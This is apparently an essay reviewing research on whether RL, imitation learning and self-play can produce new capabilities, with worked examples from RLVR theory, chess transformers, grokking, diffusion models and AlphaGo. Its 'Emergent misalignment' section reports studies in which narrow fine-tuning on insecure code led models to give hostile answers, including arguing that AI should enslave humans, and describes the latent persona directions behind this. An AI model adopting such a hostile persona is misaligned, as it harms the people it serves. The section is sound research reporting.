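A process reward that confirms each correct token reduces the worst-case number of queries from $k^N$ to $Nk$, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of options for each. The same reduction occurs with a combination lock that has 128 dials of 32 positions each. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a thief may need $32^{128}$ attempts, about $10^{192}$. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the thief needs at most $128 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ turns.

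A synthetic experiment used the same values of $N$ and $k$. The prompts were noisy versions of 32 patterns, and after supervised training the model's probability of giving the correct response was below $10^{-12}$ for four of them. Policy gradient training with an outcome reward, run for 4,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each, didn't improve any of the four. This was to be expected, since at the starting probabilities the whole run had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing even one correct response to them. With a process reward, the average probability of a correct response on these four patterns rose.

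This escape depends on a checker that gives a lot of information. If it confirms each token of the only correct response, the learner can find the whole response with at most $k$ guesses per token, and training becomes much like learning from a demonstration. A proof assistant, which is a more realistic checker, can confirm that a step is valid without anybody knowing the full proof, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, so the learner still has to search. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently.

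### Losing coverage while the reward rises

The base model's coverage helps only if it survives training, because the rollouts come from the current policy. Huang and colleagues show that a plain policy gradient can destroy good coverage even while the expected reward rises.

A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose the best answer to a prompt earns 1 and has probability 0.2. A decent answer earns 0.9 and has probability 0.6. Hundreds of worthless answers earn 0 and share the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.74. If each answer has its own softmax score, the exact gradient changes that score by

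$$\eta\,\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\eta$ the step size. With $\eta = 1$, the best answer's score rises by $0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.052$ and the decent answer's by $0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.096$. After the softmax, the average reward has risen to about 0.752, but the probability of the best answer has fallen to about 0.197. The decent answer gains more simply because it was more common to begin with.

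In this example the probability of the best answer eventually recovers, once the worthless answers have nearly disappeared. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the decline is far more severe, which they call coverage collapse. The base model gives the best response at least one time in six, so best-of-$N$ sampling would find it within a few samples. But before the policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, the expected wait for the best response grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the number of training steps grows with it. This happens even with exact gradients and separate parameters for every response, so neither unlucky samples nor interference between prompts can be the cause.

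Many training methods try to limit this collapse by subtracting a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the base model. A strong penalty would preserve coverage, but it would also stop the policy from getting close to the maximum reward. If the penalty is weak enough to let the policy get that close, it doesn't prevent the collapse.

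The theorem's direct relevance to RLVR is limited because its construction needs partial rewards. With a single prompt and a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response, so coverage can't get worse while the reward rises. With several prompts, coverage can get worse even as the average reward rises. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easy prompt from 50% to 90% and lowers it on a hard one from 1% to 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 25.5% to about 45%, but the expected number of samples needed for a correct response, averaged over the two prompts, grows from 51 to about 5,000. This can happen only if the prompts affect each other through shared parameters, which the theorem's setup excludes by design.

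Huang and colleagues analyse a remedy in which the current policy becomes the new reference after a number of steps, and training continues with a strong penalty for moving away from it. Each round allows only a modest change, but the changes accumulate. If a round solved its penalised problem perfectly, it would multiply the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$, where a larger $\eta$ now means a weaker penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. The best response has the largest multiplier, so its probability can't fall. In the small example, one perfect round with $\eta = 1$ raises it from 0.2 to about 0.245.

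After $t$ perfect rounds, the policy is within $\ln \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$ of the maximum expected reward. Real rounds are imperfect, but if each is close enough to perfect, almost the same bound holds, and on most prompts the policy always keeps at least half of the base model's chance of giving a best response. For linear models, versions of PPO (a widely used policy-gradient algorithm) and GRPO with such resets need a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ instead of exponential.

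Even if the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts, $\ln \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is only about 21, so with $\eta = 1$ about 210 perfect rounds would bring the policy within 0.1 of the maximum. But a perfect round requires knowing the reward of every response, including those the policy has never sampled. When the algorithm has to learn from samples, the number of samples the guarantee requires grows in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ itself, so nearly all the effort goes into finding a successful response.

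Resets preserve a base model's coverage but don't add to it. Preserving coverage may also be harder in practice than in the theorem. Wu and colleagues found that models from ProRL, a training recipe with periodic resets, lost solutions to more questions than they gained. Some of the loss in RLVR may occur at the start of an answer. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that, on arithmetic tasks, training made models less likely to begin alternative solutions but didn't reduce their ability to complete them.

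### The argument from zero probability

The best-known claim about the limits of RLVR is that the base model constrains what training can reach. Wu and colleagues call this constraint an "invisible leash" in the title of their paper. In its strict form, the claim is that the trained model can produce only answers that the base model could already produce. The argument is that a policy never samples an answer to which it gives zero probability, so that answer never earns a reward and training never makes it more likely.

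An update that only reweights existing probabilities cannot produce an answer whose probability is zero, since zero times any factor is still zero. But a softmax gives no token a probability of exactly zero, so this strict argument applies only to answers that the sampler excludes. Wu and colleagues now make this point too, and have changed their paper's subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin". For all other answers, the remaining limit is the number of samples drawn.

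An appendix to the current version works out what ideal reweighting does with a 0/1 reward. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability $c$, the new probability is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for reward over staying close to the base model. An update that lifts a question from one success in 10,000 to one in two lifts another from one in a billion to about one in 100,000. The second question is still hard, but at the new rate a training step of 768 attempts would contain a success about once in 130 steps, instead of once in 1.3 million.

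Ideal reweighting also multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so it can't lose any of them, and pass@k can't fall for any $k$. When a real model does lose solutions during RLVR, the cause must be some departure from the ideal, such as limited sampling or the side effects of shared parameters. The losses therefore look more like a fault of current methods than an unavoidable result of learning from reward.

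When samples are limited, the size of the test also matters. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a base model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is below about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. But at a rate just under that bound, about a quarter of training steps devoted to such questions would contain a success. So training can easily teach a model to solve a question that looked unsolvable in a very thorough test.

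### How better steps make a new whole

A model can also learn to solve a problem that it never solved in training. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 60% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of a complete solution is $0.6^{20}$, or about 4 in 100,000. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 in 100.

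| Reliability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 36% |

At the level of single steps, this is sharpening, because the model already got each step right more often than not. But for a 40-step problem, the same improvement cuts the expected number of samples needed to get a correct solution from about 750 million to about eight, so in practice the complete solution is new to the model. People who agree on all these numbers can therefore still disagree about whether RL created anything, depending on whether they look at single steps or the whole solution.

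Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, base their account of RLVR on this effect, which they call the multiplicative barrier. In their example, a model completes all five steps of a problem about 0.24% of the time if each step succeeds 30% of the time, and about 17% of the time if each succeeds 70% of the time. They tested the idea by training language models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems. Of the multi-step problems the models failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterwards, with an average success rate of 60% on those problems.

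Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail, which is a fairly weak criterion. At a success rate of 0.24%, a model needs only about 410 attempts on average to solve a problem, and it would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time. With the 8,192 attempts that Wu and colleagues allowed in some tests, the same problem would almost certainly count as one the base model could already solve. The multiplicative barrier supports a strong claim of novelty only when the chain is long or the early steps are quite unreliable.

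The barrier also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If a model understands a type of problem 60% of the time and then gets every step right, its success rate is 60% for any number of steps, so there is no barrier. If it can notice and repair mistakes, a long solution may also have a higher success rate than the product of its step accuracies. Wang and colleagues found that this product correlated with final accuracy at between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that the steps matter, but a high correlation doesn't show that the two are equal.

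### From easy problems to hard ones

If a model trained only on the 20-step problem, with a 60% chance of getting each step right, about 97% of batches of 768 attempts would contain no success. But about a fifth of attempts at three-step problems would succeed. If practice on these raised the success rate per step to 80%, and the 20-step problem used the same kinds of step, about 1.2% of attempts at it would succeed. A batch of 768 would then contain about nine successes, and the model could train on the 20-step problem directly.

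This works only if a gain on one problem carries over to another, which depends on how the model shares its parameters. In a tabular model, where every response to every prompt has its own parameter, nothing carries over. Huang and colleagues and Foster and colleagues also study linear softmax models, in which the score of a response is a weighted sum of its features and all prompts use the same weights. If a rollout $y$ on prompt $x$ earns a reward of 1, the policy-gradient update changes the score of a response $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ by

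$$\eta\,\bigl\langle \phi(x',y'),\; \phi(x,y)-\bar\phi(x)\bigr\rangle$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\bar\phi(x)$ is its average over the policy's current responses to $x$. The angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If a short sum and a long one both involve carrying a digit, and a feature records whether the response does this correctly, a success on the short sum raises the score of the correct answer to the long one. The model need never have sampled that answer. The zero-probability argument ignores this route, because it treats each answer as if it could gain only from its own rewards.

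Shared features do not guarantee progress. In the synthetic experiment of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the 32 patterns were nearly perpendicular vectors, so features tied to one pattern had almost no overlap with those tied to another. This probably largely explains why success on the other patterns didn't help with the four on which the model started near zero. The overlap can also be negative, so that success on one problem makes another harder. Wang and colleagues found that their Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had handled well before training, while the Qwen models lost much less.

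### Linear models and worst cases

In a linear model, the features stay fixed during training, and so does the overlap between any two problems. A deep network can change its features, which may create connections between problems that had none or damage useful connections. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that later training of large models behaves roughly as if the features were frozen. If so, the linear theorems may be a fair guide to short training runs, but they are a weaker guide to long ones because the features have more time to change.

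The lower bounds are also worst cases. They establish that some problem is too hard for every algorithm of a certain kind. The problems in the proofs tend to offer no clues, as when a single good response is hidden among countless bad ones. Most mathematics and programming problems do offer clues, since a failed proof may contain a useful lemma and a program that fails one test may need only a small repair. Many tasks also have a huge number of correct responses, which differ in wording or method, whereas Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume exactly one. The relevant success rate is the total probability of all correct responses, which can be far higher than the probability of any one of them.

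These differences don't all favour RL. The theorems with positive results rely on accurate process rewards, features that suit the task, or training rounds that come close to their ideal result. None of the theorems predicts how much success on one problem will help a deep network with another, so researchers have to measure it.

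## Experiments with supervised training alone

According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), imitation learning aims to replicate an expert's behaviour, and designers generally don't intend the result to outperform the expert. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether it could. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on human chess games from Lichess. Each 50-million-parameter model learned only from games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It saw each game's moves as text, along with the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

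Zhang and colleagues then played each model against three weak settings of Stockfish. With the sampling temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

### Why copying fails and voting works

Exact imitation can't produce this result, and the proof takes one line. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the data in every position, and player $i$ has policy $f_i$. A network that fits the data perfectly reproduces their average policy $\bar f$. If $R$ is the expected reward, then

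$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. More data or a bigger network doesn't help, since the proof already assumes a perfect fit.

Lowering the temperature breaks the assumption of exact imitation. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a $T$ below 1 favours the outputs that were already most likely. Suppose three players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that the other two never make.

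| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B | Blunder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Exact imitation | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The good move wins the vote, even though none of the three players favours it, because they all give it some support and each favours a different blunder. If all three favoured the same blunder, that blunder would win every vote, and the model would play worse than any of them.

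The chess results fit this account fairly well. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data varied less. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same relation doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. The measured variety of moves in common positions fell as the cap rose, although three datasets are weak evidence of a trend.

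Most middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so the vote can't be a literal count. The network has to infer what other players would have done there, and the theory assumes it can.

Here, averaging out errors produces a standard of play absent from the data without requiring any new individual moves. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is not evidence of solutions a human expert couldn't devise. Voting may even remove such solutions. In the three-move position from the first section, the policy gives the only winning move a probability of 0.01, so at a temperature near zero it would never play that move.

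### Combining what different sources know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew part of it and wrote short texts. Averaging worked as before. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, a model fine-tuned on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero.

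The second route, called skill selection, depends on experts writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's. Suppose also that the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law, and the cryptographer 90% of the text about cryptography. A model that copies this text exactly is right 90% of the time on both subjects, while each expert averages 50% on an even mixture of questions. The one-line proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone contributes equally to every subject. In the experiment, training on text from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

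Unlike the first two routes, the third, skill generalisation, yields answers that no expert had. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, and the model is tested on where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On two-step questions that combined facts from different experts, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for guessing from simple word associations.

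The model is composing facts to give answers that weren't in the training data, but its score is low given its almost perfect recall of the single facts. Two almost certain steps should together succeed close to 100% of the time, so the weak point must be the linking of the steps inside the network. When the model wrote out the intermediate name first, its score rose above 60%, because each half of the question was then an ordinary lookup. Abreu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the share of such questions a model misses, despite knowing both parts, doesn't shrink in larger models. They say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery".

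Composition can go further when the parts being combined are rules. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's choice of move in about 525 million positions. They had first removed every position that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. On boards with extra pieces, 97% of the trained network's moves were legal. It solved 55% of the puzzles with such positions, compared with 59% of ordinary puzzles.

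The network's strategy was much less adaptable. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last in a Horde tournament against weak engines, though it won 76 of 250 games as Black by taking pieces, a habit that is also useful in ordinary chess. It had neither seen examples of Horde nor practised it, so the experiment shows fairly directly how far habits from one game carry over to another. Training by trial would have supplied the missing information about which habits lose.

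### An algorithm that is in none of the examples

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on sums that wrap round at 113. The training data consisted of 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, each with its answer. The examples included no explanation of how to add, or even any indication that the symbols stood for numbers.

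The network soon got every training example right while failing on the rest, which means that it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues then took the network apart and found that it had learned to add by rotation:

1. It converts each input, $a$ and $b$, into sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. This places each number at an angle on a circle.
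2. It multiplies these values in pairs and adds or subtracts the products, following the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. The result is the sum of the two angles.
3. It scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It adds up these scores for several values of $k$.

The last step is needed because a single circle barely separates the correct answer from nearby ones. With $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and a candidate that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. When these five circles are added with equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and a candidate that is off by one scores about −2.

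There is strong evidence that the network computes this way. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's output scores with a fitted sum of the five cosines also lowered the error on unseen pairs.

This experiment tested Sutton's claim about gradient descent, since a memorised list and a general rule both fitted the training data. The result partly supports Sutton, because the network generalised only when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights by shrinking every parameter slightly at each step. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure, though they cite other work that argues for exceptions. But weight decay contains no information about addition and doesn't evaluate answers. According to an explanation reviewed in *Understanding AI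 from the Inside* (2026), a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and the generalising one replaces the other because it is more efficient under weight decay. A rule, unlike a memorised list, doesn't have to grow with the number of examples. The explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

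The algorithm doesn't seem to depend on one design of network. Other transformers average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of a single procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the candidates and the answer is where the remaining sets overlap. They found the same pattern in simpler and deeper networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric mechanism even in a model that gives its answers as images. The novelty therefore probably comes from the regularity of the task together with the pressure towards efficient solutions. Neither the data nor the untrained network contained the mechanism, but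 the trigonometric identities it uses have been known for centuries.

This kind of training can also fail on other simple rules, such as parity, which is 0 if a string of bits has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number. In one setting in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model trained on next-token prediction with moderately noisy examples gave answers that had no apparent correlation with the true parity. Reinforcement learning afterwards could still produce a model that generalised. Gradient descent on examples can therefore fail to find a rule even when the rule is short and fits the data.

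### Images composed from patches

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out that if the network learned this task perfectly on a finite set of images, every run would end at one of those images. At each step, the ideal calculation estimates which training image the noisy picture came from and moves the picture towards it, which makes that image look more likely at the next step. Any originality must therefore come from failing to meet the training objective perfectly. They ask why the images that result from this failure look good.

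Their explanation relies on two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the change to each pixel depends only on a small patch around it. Equivariance means that the network treats a patch the same way regardless of its position in the picture. Under these constraints, each patch moves towards some patch in the training data, and distant parts of the picture can follow different training images.

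Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model would generate only those two. A model limited to 3 × 3 pixel patches can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its own patch. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, but a single black pixel on white doesn't. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with picture size.

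The theory gives explicit formulas, so Kamb and Ganguli could predict what a trained network would draw from a given sample of noise, calibrating only the patch size at each stage. On four sets of small images, the median $r^2$ between prediction and output was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching network, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formulas also reproduce a familiar fault, in which some shirts are drawn with three sleeves. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of a garment can start to become a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves there are already.

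Like the sonar network, these models are a counterexample to Sutton's split between good copies and random novelty, since their pictures are both new and locally coherent. The novelty comes from an architectural bias. Every pixel copies the centre of some training patch, but the whole images are new to the data, which in Boden's terms is combinational creativity. It is less clear whether the theory explains larger image generators, because most of them use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For one small model with attention, the theory's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory of pure memorisation.

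### AlphaFold and learning from one's own output

AlphaFold's results are also new to people. DeepMind trained the 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, on structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The loss measured how far each predicted structure was from the known one. The network receives the protein's own sequence and related sequences from other organisms, which are informative because two positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact. The design also has some geometry built in to encourage consistent distances between the parts of a protein.

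In the 2020 round of CASP, a competition to predict unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. It produced new predictions by generalising from evolutionary records, helped by a useful bias in its architecture. Training didn't produce a new strategy, and AlphaFold's failures follow from what it relied on. Accuracy drops sharply when only a few related sequences exist. The system usually returns a single shape even for proteins that switch between two, and it is unreliable about the effects of a single mutation.

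AlphaFold's training also included a round of selection. DeepMind used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the laboratory data, which improved accuracy. This resembles rejection fine-tuning, except that the predictions were selected using the model's own confidence instead of a checker.

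Without a filter or fresh data, training on a model's own output tends to destroy variety. Suppose a model produces some rare kind of sentence once in a thousand samples, and the next model learns from 1,000 of those samples. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the rare kind. In that case, a successor that copies the frequencies exactly will never produce it, and neither will any later model. Rare discoveries are lost in this way along with rare mistakes, because imitation doesn't distinguish between them. Low-temperature sampling would speed up the loss, since it is designed to suppress rare outputs. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeatedly fine-tuning a small language model on its predecessor's text caused this loss of variety, which they called model collapse. Rare content disappeared first, and later models got worse at predicting real text.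 Keeping a tenth of the original data in the mixture greatly reduced the damage.

### Emergent misalignment

Supervised training can also change behaviour on tasks its examples don't cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of such answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented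 the same flawed code as material for a security course.

The hostile answers are new to the fine-tuning data, which contained only code. It is less clear whether they are new to the model. Nadaf sampled 400 answers from an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and none was misaligned. By the $3/n$ rule, this shows only that the model's rate of misaligned answers was probably below 0.75%, so it may have given them rarely or, in practice, never.

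Nadaf examined the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. He ran the model on the same text twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activity between the two runs defined a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding Nadaf's directions to the model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

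This is good evidence that the behaviour was latent, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't separate the broad effect from the narrow one. The model had also already been through instruction tuning, so the directions may not have come from pretraining.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace emergent misalignment to training data. Using a tool that splits a network's activity into more interpretable features, they found that amplifying one feature in a 27-billion-parameter model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Amplifying randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The web texts that activated the harmful features most strongly were mostly stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning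 on those texts didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This may be because a harmful answer shows the assistant itself acting as a villain, whereas a story only teaches the model about villains.

A latent hostile persona would not by itself explain why training on code brings it out, because learning only to write bad code would fit the examples equally well. Soligo and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), propose that the optimiser can reach the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. Emergent misalignment would then resemble grokking, in which training also settles on a general solution that the examples don't require.

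Some findings fit the latent account less well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models also became less consistent when playing any one character, which suggests that training damaged something in the models as well as amplifying what was already there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose pretraining texts differed in how they portrayed AI. All four became misaligned after the narrow fine-tuning, so stories about hostile AI are probably not the main source of the misalignment, though the data still contained human villains.

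On balance, the behaviour was mostly latent, and fine-tuning made it far more frequent. Researchers usually discuss such sharpening as a possible limit of reinforcement learning, but here it came from supervised training on examples that contained none of the behaviour.

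## Systems that learned games by playing themselves

Networks that copy weak chess players can outplay them, mostly by making fewer blunders. Some programs that learned by playing themselves started from random moves, became stronger than any human and changed how experts play. These programs are the clearest evidence that training can produce strategies new to people, which is why Sutton relies on them.

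The first famous case was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. According to *Student of Games*, TD-Gammon reached master level through self-play. Its network estimated each side's chances of winning from any position. On each turn, the program tried every legal move for its dice roll and chose the one that led to the best estimate. Training moved each position's estimate towards the next position's estimate, and the final position's estimate towards the actual result. The dice supplied much of the variation, because they kept forcing the games into positions the program wouldn't have chosen.

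With an opening roll of 4-1 or 5-1, most experts used the 1 to "slot", which means putting a lone checker on a valuable point and hoping to cover it before the opponent hits it. TD-Gammon rated it better to use the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers. Players already knew this move, but experts concluded that it was better only after playing out both options many times, and they then largely stopped slotting with these rolls. Today's backgammon programs, which use the same basic method, also rate it higher. TD-Gammon's strongest versions weren't entirely self-taught, since they also used features of the position that Tesauro had designed.

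### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

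AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project, as saying that players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. Some spectators thought the operator had made a mistake. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

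Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee had larger networks and learned from stronger self-play games, but it was similar in most respects. DeepMind built AlphaGo in four stages:

1. A policy network learned by supervised training to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves in games it hadn't seen.
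2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and improved by policy gradient, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It came to beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. The improved policy played 30 million games against itself. A value network then learned, again by supervised training, to predict the winner from a single position in each game.
4. During a match, a tree search used the human-trained policy network to suggest moves and the value network to judge the resulting positions.

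The search runs many simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, $P(a)$ is the probability from the policy network, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has visited the move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which favours moves humans are likely to play but shrinks as the search visits them. At the end of each simulation, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. After all the simulations, it plays the move with the most visits.

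Suppose the policy network gives a natural move a probability of 30% and an odd one 0.01%, and the search starts with equal value estimates for both. The odd move's bonus exceeds the natural move's only after the natural move has had about 3,000 visits. The search then tries the odd move once, which halves its bonus. This bonus is so small that the odd move can become the most visited only if its evaluations turn out to be better.

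The human-trained network supplied most of the variation in AlphaGo's search, but it gave move 37 a very low probability. The exploration bonus ensured that the search could still reach the move, and the value network and playouts then favoured it. Silver and colleagues also tried using the stronger self-play policy to suggest moves, but it worked less well. They think this is because people choose from a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The self-play policy was better, however, for training the value network.

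Most legal moves in Go are bad and people rarely play them, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 is unremarkable in itself. A program that sampled moves from the human-trained network would occasionally have played move 37, but nothing would have indicated that it was better than the other rare moves. The move was new to people in the sense that experts would have rejected it.

A low probability could also hurt AlphaGo. Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move, which AlphaGo's search had barely considered, turned a losing position around. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* in 2016 that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing this move, too, at about 1 in 10,000.

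### Training a network on its own search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a single network that had random parameters and gave both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. Training repeated the following loop:

1. In each position, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network.
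2. It chooses a move according to the search's visit counts and plays on until the game ends.
3. Gradient descent trains the network to predict the visit counts and the winner.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $v$ is the predicted result, $\pi_a$ is move $a$'s share of the search visits, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for that move. The last term is weight decay, with a constant $c$ of its own. The middle term is ordinary supervised training, except that the example to copy comes from the search instead of a person.

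The earlier three-move position, where the policy plays the winning move C with probability 0.01, shows why this works so well. A policy gradient raises C's score by only about $0.01\eta$ per rollout on average. If a search instead looks ahead, finds that C wins, and gives it 1,450 of its 1,600 visits, the target for C is about 0.91. One supervised update then raises C's score by $(0.91-0.01)\eta = 0.90\eta$, about 90 times as much, because the search has already explored and evaluated the moves. The better network makes the next search stronger, so improvements can accumulate.

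The program also needs a way to try moves to which the network has come to assign low probability. In each position of a self-play game, random noise makes up a quarter of the initial move probabilities. The noise is concentrated on a few moves. On a nearly empty board, it raises the probability of about two randomly chosen moves by at least 2.5 percentage points, which is enough for the search to examine them.

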